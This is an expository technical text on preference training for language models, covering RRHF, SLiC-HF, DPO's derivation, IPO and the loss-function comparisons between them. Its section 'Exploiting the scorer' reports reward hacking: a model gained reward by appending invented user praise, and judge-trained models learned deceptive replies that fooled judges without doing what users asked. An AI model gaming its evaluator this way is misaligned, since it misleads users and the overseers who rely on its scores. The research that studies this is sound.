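### RRHF on dialogues

Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. They started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. In the main experiment, Alpaca generated four replies to each query, and the researchers added the two from the dataset. A public reward model, trained on the same dataset, then scored all six. RRHF's loss therefore used human preferences indirectly, through the reward model's scores, which matched the human choice in 68.49% of test pairs.

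The same reward model also scored the results. Alpaca's replies had an average reward of −1.18, and training with either RRHF or PPO raised it to −1.03. The replies that people had preferred in the dataset averaged −1.24. Human annotators also found RRHF and PPO close, with 27 wins for RRHF, 48 ties and 25 losses. RRHF had 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses against the preferred replies.

When RRHF generated its candidates with ordinary beam search, removing the ranking loss lowered the reward from −1.03 to −1.14. Without that loss, RRHF just fine-tunes on the best reply, which improved the reward over Alpaca's by only 0.04. Comparing better and worse replies therefore produced most of RRHF's gain, a larger share than in SLiC-HF.

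Yuan and colleagues also tested calibration by measuring how often a model gave a higher per-token log-probability to the reply that people preferred. Alpaca did so in 45.13% of pairs, which is worse than chance, and the PPO model in 46.03%. RRHF reached 61.75%, not far below the reward model that had supplied its labels. PPO had therefore improved the replies about as much as RRHF did without making the model's probabilities a better guide to quality. RRHF improved both, as one would expect from a loss that uses the probabilities of finished outputs.

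### What was new

SLiC-HF and RRHF took human preference labels from RLHF and losses from candidate calibration. They contributed the combination and evidence that it could match PPO. The combination could already have been proposed in 2022, when Liu and colleagues wrote in *BRIO* that the quality measure could take many forms, and Zhao and colleagues mentioned human feedback in the SLiC paper as something their similarity function made unnecessary.

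SLiC-HF and RRHF also broke with automatic metrics less completely than their names suggest. Unlike ROUGE, a trained ranker learns from human judgments and needs no reference text, but it is still a program that evaluates texts, and so a metric. The main versions of both methods trained a model to agree with an automatic scorer. Only a variant of SLiC-HF, which had a ranker win rate of 82.92%, trained directly on the human comparisons without a scorer.

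Even the original labels did not have to come from people. Zhao and colleagues noted that SLiC-HF would work the same way with judgments from a language model, which Anthropic researchers had already used in place of human ones in 2022. Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT score replies from four models, including ChatGPT itself, and trained a model called Wombat on the scores. On a test of 80 questions, Wombat scored 612 points, while an Alpaca model trained only to imitate ChatGPT's replies scored 574.

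### Automatic scorers as labellers

In 2025 and 2026, labels for preference training often came from language-model judges or translation metrics. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a small example from November 2026. A model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight candidates for each of 32 prompts, and a language-model judge compared 382 pairs of them twice each. The 307 pairs with consistent verdicts were used directly as preference pairs, without a reward model. DPO training on the first 89 took less than five minutes. In a blind comparison on held-out prompts, the new model won 18 times, lost twice and tied four times against the old one.

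Comparing each pair twice, once in each order, is a sensible precaution. In Liu and colleagues' study, which trained BART on GPT-4 rankings, swapping the order of two summaries changed GPT-4's verdict in about half of cases. The summaries were close in quality, and human experts agreed only 55% of the time. But their disagreements were at least about the summaries, whereas a verdict that depends on order is noise. The 2026 judge was consistent across the two orders in about 80% of pairs.

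A judge's verdict can also leave out information contained in the judge's internal state. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) labelled the same pairs twice, once with the judge's verdicts and once with a probe, a small classifier that takes that state as input and is trained on a limited number of human labels. It then trained small models on each set with DPO. The probe's labels gave better results in four of five cases and equal results in the fifth, although some of the gains were small.

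Automatic labels may work better with some losses than with others. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also used a probe to relabel the Helpful and Harmless data. In a small human evaluation, DPO did worse with the probe's labels than with the 50,000 original ones, though better than with random labels. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed lead instead of an ever larger one, did better with the probe's labels than with the originals. The researchers attributed DPO's weaker result to its sensitivity to wrong labels.

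Machine translation has moved furthest back towards metrics. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a 2024 modification of DPO, takes three translations of each sentence: one from GPT-4, one from a smaller model and the reference from the dataset. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) explains that CPO uses two learned metrics to choose the best of the three. BRIO and SLiC measured every candidate against the reference text, but CPO treats the reference as another candidate, so a model's translation can rank above it.

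People agree with such metrics only moderately. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), annotators rated 200 pairs of Spanish translations without knowing which translation in each pair was labelled better by the metric. They preferred that translation in 112 pairs and the other in 66, with 22 ties, so they disagreed with a third of the labels. Many of these disagreements were probably over translations of similar quality, since the average ratings were 74.97 for the translations labelled better and 72.79 for the others.

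Human comparisons do not necessarily solve the problem. Berger and colleagues cite earlier findings that people compare translations less reliably than they rate them on a five-point scale, and suggest using post-edits instead. When a translator corrects a machine translation, the corrected version should be better than the original, so the two form a preference pair without anyone having to judge them. The evaluation again relied on learned metrics. For English-to-Russian translation, fine-tuning on the corrections scored 93.55 on one of them, XCOMET-XXL, and adding a preference loss on the pairs raised the score to 94.76.

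Some tasks need neither a judge nor a metric, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. Reinforcement learning with these checks has produced strong reasoning models. Summaries, advice and fiction can't be checked this way, so training on them still depends on a scorer that can be wrong.

### Exploiting the scorer

A model can learn its scorer's mistakes during training. Yuan and colleagues found that with RRHF, a reply could get a higher reward if it continued with an invented exchange in which the user called it helpful and harmless, so they cut off everything after the first turn before scoring. They observed more such exploitation when the model generated new candidates during training.

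Translation metrics have similar weaknesses. *M²PO* (2025) warns that learned metrics can favour fluent translations over faithful ones, and adds a separate penalty for translation errors. *Mending the Holes* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, also found that flawed translations could score well on such metrics, and tested its countermeasure with human annotators. They preferred the new model's translations to the original model's in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% for English to Kannada, with ties in another 34% and 39%. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organise the main annual translation competition, warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality metrics to select their outputs. They said human evaluation would replace it.

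Language-model judges can show the same distortion. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to select translations from Chinese to English, the average score from Prometheus 2 rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the score from the translation metric COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. The effect was milder when a metric only selected training data. For English to Chinese, a model trained on data chosen by one learned metric scored higher than a model trained on random data on all nine metrics, including two that only count matching text. This suggests that a biased scorer can still be useful for training.

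*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far exploitation can go. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training another model by reinforcement learning. Liu is also the first author of BRIO.

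When models were trained with judges that didn't reason, their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with reward models and human judges. Models trained with reasoning judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but they had learned to write deceptive responses that persuaded judges without doing what the user asked. These responses also persuaded GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. When GPT-4.1 judged a creative-writing benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much more capable model.

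A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict these results. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b than in their effects on training. Validation accuracies such as SLiC-HF's 71.34% and 73.23% are therefore a limited guide to how well a scorer will work as a source of labels, because training can produce outputs unlike those in the validation set.

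Losses that use a fixed set of candidates should be less exposed to such exploits, because the model cannot keep trying new outputs until one gets a high score it doesn't deserve. But a mistaken label still does harm. If the candidates include a fluent mistranslation and the metric ranks it first, the loss will make it more probable.

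## What the Bradley-Terry derivation added

SLiC-HF and RRHF train a model to rank outputs correctly, but neither method specifies what probabilities the model should end up with. Rafailov and colleagues worked out which distribution over outputs maximises the RLHF objective, then found a loss on preference pairs that this distribution minimises.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the model $P$ that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

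$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ and writing out the KL divergence turns this into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

The next step defines a new distribution, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward:

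$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of $P^*$, the quantity to minimise is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $P$, and the KL divergence is zero only if $P = P^*$, so $P^*$ is the optimum.

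Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With $\beta = 10$, they are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, much closer to the reference probabilities.

A real prompt has far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute $Z(x)$, so the formula is of little direct use. But solving it for the reward gives

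$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ becomes

$$\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P^*(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P^*(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

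In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 0.97 for the third output and −0.03 for the second. The log-ratios differ by 1, as do the two outputs' rewards.

Nobody knows $P^*$, so DPO puts the model in training in its place and adjusts that model until it predicts the recorded preferences as well as possible. For one preference pair, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

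This is the loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model, except that the implicit reward $\beta \log (P/P_{\mathrm{ref}})$ replaces the output of a separate network.

The cancellation assumes only that both outputs answer the same prompt. The other steps assume more:

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Objective | A single number expresses the value of each output, and the KL penalty is the right restraint |
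| Closed-form optimum | The model can represent any distribution over outputs, and the reference model gives every output some probability |
| Substitution into Bradley-Terry | The chance of preferring an output is a logistic function of the difference in reward |
| Fitting to preference pairs | The comparisons suffice to determine the differences, and training finds the lowest possible loss |

Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for ranked lists, the case Liu and colleagues had designed BRIO for. It assumes that people pick a candidate as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then pick the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. $Z(x)$ cancels here too.

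### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that replacing the reward with a log-ratio loses no generality, even though a reward model can return any numbers. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal model, because adding the same bonus to every output for a prompt doesn't favour any of them.

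Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are therefore equivalent to 100, 101 and 102, and also to −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, the log-ratios from the example. According to the theorem, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log (P/P_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some distribution $P$. A further proof shows that there is only one, the member for which $Z(x) = 1$. An unrestricted language model can therefore represent any preferences that a reward model can.

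The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, but training covers only a few outputs per prompt, so their probabilities can drift. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cal-DPO* that a pairwise loss constrains the difference between two implicit rewards but not their values, so the probability of the preferred output can fall during training.

### A loss shape, a scale and a target

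The derivation supplies a logistic loss, an interpretation of the model's log-ratios as rewards, and a target distribution for training. Stiennon and colleagues had already trained reward models with the logistic loss in 2020, and machine translation researchers had applied it to candidates ranked by a metric in 2011.

In *Tuning as Ranking*, which Liu and colleagues credit in *BRIO*, Hopkins and May (2011) wanted a better way to tune the statistical translation systems of the time. Such a system scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features, and tuning meant finding good weights. For each sentence, Hopkins and May generated up to 1,500 candidates and scored them with a version of BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with reference translations. They sampled 5,000 pairs of candidates, discarded those whose scores differed by less than 0.05 (on a scale from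 0 to 1), and kept the 50 pairs with the largest differences. They then trained a classifier to pick the better candidate in each pair from the difference between the two candidates' features, and used its weights in the translation system.

The classifier was indeed logistic. Hopkins and May used a program called MegaM, which fits maximum entropy models, as Daume (2004) explains in *MEGA Model Optimization Package*. "Maximum entropy" is another name for logistic regression. With $s(y)$ for the weighted sum of a candidate's features, the basic loss for a pair was therefore

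$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$$

Replacing $s(y)$ with the implicit reward gives the DPO loss, which is logistic. Hopkins and May ranked candidates in 2011 with both a logistic loss and the hinge loss of a support vector machine, and they report similar results. Their method otherwise differed greatly from DPO. It tuned between 15 and about 6,000 weights, and its scores were not the probabilities of a language model.

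The Bradley-Terry derivation gave the numbers in the loss an interpretation, which was new to losses of this kind. The margins in SLiC and BRIO were chosen because they worked, and they have no meaning outside the experiment. In DPO, a lead of 1 in implicit reward corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people will choose the better output. The parameter $\beta$ converts between this scale and the model's probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a lead of 1 means that the ratio of the better output's probability to the worse one's is about 22,000 times what it was under the reference model.

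BRIO's ranking term enforces only an order, while DPO's loss has a specific distribution, $P^*$, as its minimum. $P^*$ itself was not new, and Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work for it, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control. Their invention was the change of variables, which makes preference pairs enough to train a model toward $P^*$ without a separate reward model and without computing $Z(x)$.

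Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimizes for this target. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They compared reward with KL divergence from the reference model across 22 runs, using several methods and settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even against a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's rewards. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the reference texts in about 61% of cases, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Both results support the derivation, but neither experiment included a ranking loss like SLiC's, so they cannot show that the derivation led to better models than candidate calibration would have.

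### How hard each pair pulls

The practical difference between hinge and logistic losses lies in their gradients. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the gradient of DPO's loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log P(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log P(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other. The gradient of SLiC's ranking term contains the same expression, and only the weight in front of it differs. In SLiC, a pair has a weight of 1 until the better output leads by the full margin, and 0 afterwards. In DPO, the weight grows with the implicit reward's error, from close to zero if the better output is far ahead, to half of $\beta$ if the two are level, to close to $\beta$ if the worse output is far ahead.

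Candidates A and B from the earlier example have log-probabilities of −24 and −15. If people prefer A, and the reference model gave A −26 and B −14, then A has gained 2 and B has lost 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. A leads by 0.3, so DPO gives the pair 43% of the maximum weight. SLiC-HF's loss would give it full weight, because A's raw log-probability is still far below B's.

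Rafailov and colleagues consider DPO's weighting important because a simpler method without it, unlikelihood training, failed. Unlikelihood training raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, with constant weights. Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated dozens of times. However, this result doesn't show that the weights have to follow a logistic curve. A log-probability has no lower limit, so unlikelihood training can keep lowering it forever, and Rafailov and colleagues themselves blame this lack of a constraint for the failure. A hinge loss also gives constant weight to every pair short of the margin, but it gives no weight to pairs that have reached it. SLiC-HF uses this loss, and its summaries did not degenerate.

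### One family of convex losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the choice between hinge and logistic losses as a detail. Training a reward model, they argue, is a classification problem in which the sign of the difference in reward predicts which output people prefer. Counting wrong predictions directly gives a function that is hard to optimise, so machine learning has long replaced it with smooth or piecewise linear curves. Any such curve $f$ yields a preference loss:

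$$f(z), \qquad z = \beta \left(\log \frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO uses the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, SLiC uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - z)$, and IPO (identity preference optimisation), from Azar and colleagues, uses the squared loss $(z-1)^2$. Other classification losses, such as AdaBoost's exponential loss, give preference losses that nobody had yet proposed.

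The three curves differ most once the better output is ahead. The table gives the strength with which each loss pushes the lead upwards, with negative numbers for a push back down:

| Lead $z$ | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | −6 |

The family includes a modified version of SLiC. Zhao and colleagues compared raw log-probabilities, whereas Tang and colleagues measure the lead relative to a reference model and leave out SLiC's likelihood term. Their framework therefore shows that DPO's change of variables also works with a hinge loss, but not that SLiC already contained DPO.

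The framework also extends DPO's main theoretical result to every loss in the family. Tang and colleagues prove, without assuming Bradley-Terry, that the model with the lowest preference loss is the optimal KL-regularised model for whatever reward function minimises the same $f$. In their view, the difference between two rewards appears in the formula because RLHF maximises a single number per output.

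The logistic loss is still special because, if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's minimum corresponds to their true rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. The squared loss instead recovers the average probability that an output beats the other outputs in the data, without assumptions about how people choose. A hinge loss generally recovers only which output people prefer, not how often they prefer it.

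In experiments, the choice of loss hardly mattered. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six losses and many values of $\beta$, and had an 11-billion-parameter preference model judge the summaries. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model, and the peaks were about equally high. The peak occurred with $\beta$ near 1 for the squared loss and near 10 for the logistic and hinge losses. In a second test, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses were again roughly equal. This agrees with Hopkins and May's experience and with Zhao and colleagues' comparison of four losses for SLiC.

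Tang and colleagues also found a gap in the argument that DPO reproduces RLHF. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to outputs that the model generates, but a preference loss restrains the model only on the outputs in the dataset. The two restraints agree at the exact optimum. During training, they rose and fell together as long as the model stayed close to the reference model. They did so much less reliably when $\beta$ was small, because a small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference.

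### Preferences that are nearly certain

IPO grew out of an objection to DPO. If everyone prefers one output to another, the Bradley-Terry model can only fit this with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's loss then has no minimum at any finite difference, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart toward the same limit, however large the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is.

IPO replaces the reward with the probability that people prefer an output to one from the reference model, which can't exceed 1. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, give the resulting loss as the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. For a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the best difference in log-ratios depends on how many people prefer the better output:

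| Share of people who prefer $y^+$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Tang and colleagues reply that human preferences are almost never this certain. The disagreement among Stiennon and colleagues' labellers supports this, but many datasets contain only one label per pair, so a pair on which people would split 80 to 20 looks like a certain preference. A better defence of DPO is that training doesn't reach the minimum of the loss. The weight of a pair shrinks as the preferred response's lead grows, developers stop after a limited number of steps, and the same parameters are trained on thousands of pairs that push them in different directions.

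The objection is therefore correct about the loss's minimum but less serious for a short training run, as the similar results across losses suggest. SLiC's hinge loss never had this problem because it falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. DPO lost that fixed stopping point when it adopted a loss with a probabilistic meaning.

### Choices that no reward explains

A second criticism concerns the Bradley-Terry model itself. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state exactly when human preferences fit it. The log-odds of a preference between two outputs is the logarithm of the probability of choosing the first divided by the probability of choosing the second. In the Bradley-Terry model this equals the difference in their rewards, so for any three outputs, the log-odds for the first over the second, the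 second over the third, and the third over the first must add up to zero. Preferences fit the model if and only if this holds for every triple.

Preferences can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model even if they never contradict one another. Suppose that 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. These preferences are consistent with the ranking A, B, C, but the first two require the model to predict 88% for A over C, because the differences in reward add up. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO's best fit keeps the order but predicts about 66% for the neighbouring pairs and 80% for A over C, instead of 73% for each.

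A group's preferences can also form a cycle. If one person ranks three outputs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no reward can represent the group's preferences. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three outputs the same reward, so DPO would learn nothing from these comparisons. Wills and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dong and colleagues that traces part of the error in reward learning to such cycles.

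Wills and colleagues measure the failure by squaring the sum for each triple and averaging over triples. They prove that if no preference is too close to certain and the model's scores stay within bounds, DPO's loss stays above the theoretical optimum by an amount proportional to this average, however large the network is. They don't yet have a way to estimate the average from real data, so their result does not show how far actual human preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. In the 73% example, the extra loss is only about 0.01 per comparison.

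The criticism applies equally to RLHF, which trains its reward model with the same formula. Losses that only rank outputs can't represent cycles either, because sequence probabilities also put the outputs in a single order. They do avoid the milder problem, because a hinge loss doesn't model the percentages. Tang and colleagues suggest that preferences without a consistent order call for a different objective, such as finding a model whose outputs are preferred at least half the time over those of any other model.

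### An optimum the model cannot reach

The derivation also assumes a model that can represent any distribution over outputs. Real networks have fewer parameters than there are possible outputs, so changing the probability of one output changes those of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true reward. In that case, DPO finds the closest reward the network can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of outputs occurs in the data.

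Their example has three outputs with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter $\theta$. The model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three outputs are equally probable. Lowering $\theta$ would make the second output, which is the best, more probable. But nearly all comparisons are between the first output and the third, and the first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$. With $\beta = 10$, the probability of the best output falls from 33% to 30% and the average reward from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with the true reward would have lowered $\theta$.

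The failure occurs even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the implicit reward can take values that the network alone cannot express. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO.

A one-parameter model with such lopsided data is an extreme case, and the analysis holds only for large $\beta$, where the model stays near its starting point. Wills and colleagues also show that, under smoothness assumptions, the part of the error due to the network's limited capacity shrinks as the network grows. The comparison somewhat favors RLHF, since a real reward model also has limited capacity and learns from the same lopsided data. Still, the example disproves the general claim that DPO and RLHF find the same model, which holds only if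 the network can express the optimum.

Hu and colleagues object to the target distribution itself. Suppose that for some prompt the reference model already gives two answers 80% and 20% of the time, matching how often people prefer each. If DPO is trained on those preferences with $\beta = 1$, the optimal model gives the first answer 94% of the time. They prove that DPO, IPO and related losses cannot improve a model on prompts where it is poor without also moving it away from the ideal on prompts where it was already right. They propose losses without an implicit reward that avoid this, and report higher win rates for them.

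But DPO is only reproducing the optimum of the RLHF objective. The 94% is a mistake if the model should reflect the variety of human preferences, but a developer who wants the most popular answer every time would welcome it.

### Where DPO came from

RRHF and SLiC-HF credit the calibration methods they built on, but the DPO paper does not. Its July 2024 version, released more than a year after the first, does not cite BRIO, SLiC or RRHF. The baseline closest to those methods is unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019.

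The DPO paper's author contributions statement suggests that the method came out of work on reinforcement learning. Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and wrote an early analysis connecting DPO with weighted regression and unlikelihood training. Weighted regression trains a model on existing outputs and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. Rafailov proposed using language models as reward models and derived the loss. Two of the papers that Rafailov and colleagues cite for the $P^*$ formula are standard works on weighted regression.

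DPO and candidate calibration are therefore similar in form, but there is no record that one came from the other. The missing citations don't prove that Rafailov and colleagues were unaware of the earlier papers, but their account explains how they could have reached the loss without them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF and RRHF as concurrent with DPO, but BRIO had appeared fourteen months before DPO, and SLiC eight months before.

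## The reference model inside the comparison

DPO's loss contains the probabilities of a frozen reference model, and SLiC's rank loss doesn't. This can make the reference model look like something DPO introduced. But SLiC already had an optional penalty based on a frozen model in 2022, and RLHF had used one before that. What DPO changed was the place where the frozen model enters the objective:

$$
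\begin{aligned}
\text{SLiC (loss):}\quad & L_{\text{rank}} + \lambda \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big) \\
\text{PPO (reward):}\quad & r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \\
\text{DPO (loss):}\quad & -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log P(y^+) - \log P(y^-)\big] - \beta\big[\log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+) - \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)\big]\Big)
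\end{aligned}
$$

SLiC's KL penalty is separate from the loss that ranks candidates. It compares the next-token probabilities of the trained model and the frozen model at each position of the reference text. PPO's penalty applies to outputs the model has just generated, so it still works when the model starts to write something new. DPO uses the frozen model inside the comparison, subtracting the better output's log-probability lead under the frozen model from its lead under the trained model. This offset is constant for each pair, so it affects the pair's weight but not the direction in which the pair moves the model.

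The frozen model added little to SLiC. Zhao and colleagues measured an average gain in ROUGE of 3.48% with the rank loss alone. Adding the KL penalty raised the gain to 4.09%, while adding the ordinary likelihood term instead, which needs no second model, raised it to 4.06%. They therefore chose the likelihood term for SLiC-HF, which avoided an extra copy of the model's weights.

Yuan and colleagues also left the KL penalty out of RRHF, arguing that "the KL term degenerates". PPO averages its penalty over outputs from the model as it changes, whereas RRHF's candidates were all produced before training, so there is no such average to compute. That is true of the formula, but the model still changes during training and can drift in ways that the fixed candidates don't reveal.

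Saving memory is a weaker reason to drop DPO's offset than to drop a KL penalty. The offset requires only two numbers per pair from the frozen reference model. Neither the outputs nor that model change, so a developer can compute the numbers once and then unload the model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference model. If the pairs come from elsewhere, they fine-tune a model on the preferred outputs so that the reference model resembles the pairs' unknown source.

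### Change from the start or absolute order

The offset cancels the starting gap between candidates A and B from the earlier examples. The model gives A a log-probability of −24 and B one of −15, and people prefer A. This time the reference model is the model as it stood before training, so both implicit rewards start at zero. DPO's loss therefore starts at $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693, whatever the starting probabilities are. SLiC's loss with a margin of 1 starts at 10, because A's log-probability is 9 lower than B's.

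Suppose training moves A to −23 and B to −17. A has gained 1 and B has lost 2, a shift of 3 in A's favour. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or 0.554, while SLiC's loss is 7.

| Log-probability of A | Log-probability of B | Shift towards A | DPO loss | SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | −15 | 0 | 0.693 | 10 |
| −23 | −17 | 3 | 0.554 | 7 |
| −20 | −20 | 9 | 0.341 | 1 |
| −19 | −20 | 10 | 0.313 | 0 |

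DPO rewards change from the starting point, while SLiC requires A to be more probable than B in absolute terms. If people preferred B instead, SLiC's loss would be zero at the start, because B already leads by 9. DPO's loss would again be 0.693, and training would push B further ahead.

This can work in DPO's favour. A good long answer may start with a much lower probability than a bad short one merely because of its length. The reference model also gives the long answer a low probability, so the offset cancels most of the difference. SLiC's loss has no such offset, so training would have to make up the whole difference.

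The drawback is that DPO can satisfy its own loss without achieving the goal of candidate calibration, a model that gives better outputs higher probability. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, which shares its first author with BRIO. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2, on about 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. On held-out pairs, they checked how often the preferred answer had the higher implicit reward and how often it had the higher probability. They also report length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

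| $\beta$ | Mistral: implicit reward correct | Mistral: probability correct | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2: implicit reward correct | Tulu 2: probability correct | Tulu 2: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 43.5% | 7.57 | – | 43.9% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 | 77.3% | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 | 77.8% | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 | 76.6% | 53.6% | 10.46 |
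| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 | 75.8% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 | 75.0% | 68.0% | degenerate |

At the common setting of 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit rewards rank 71.8% of pairs correctly, but its probabilities rank only 49.5% correctly, no better than chance. Chen and colleagues had reported the same discrepancy a few months earlier and found that DPO rarely reverses the order of a pair that the reference model ranks incorrectly.

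Lowering $\beta$ improves the ranking of outputs by probability because it makes DPO move the probabilities further. A lead of 1 in implicit reward requires a shift of 10 in log-probability at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.01$. But the AlpacaEval scores peak at 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, then fall as $\beta$ gets smaller. At 0.005, the probabilities rank outputs better than at any other setting, but the Mistral model writes worse answers and the Tulu 2 model no longer writes usable text. The setting with the best ranking therefore did not produce the best writing in these models, whereas BRIO had improved both by its own measures.

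### Two losses called SLiC

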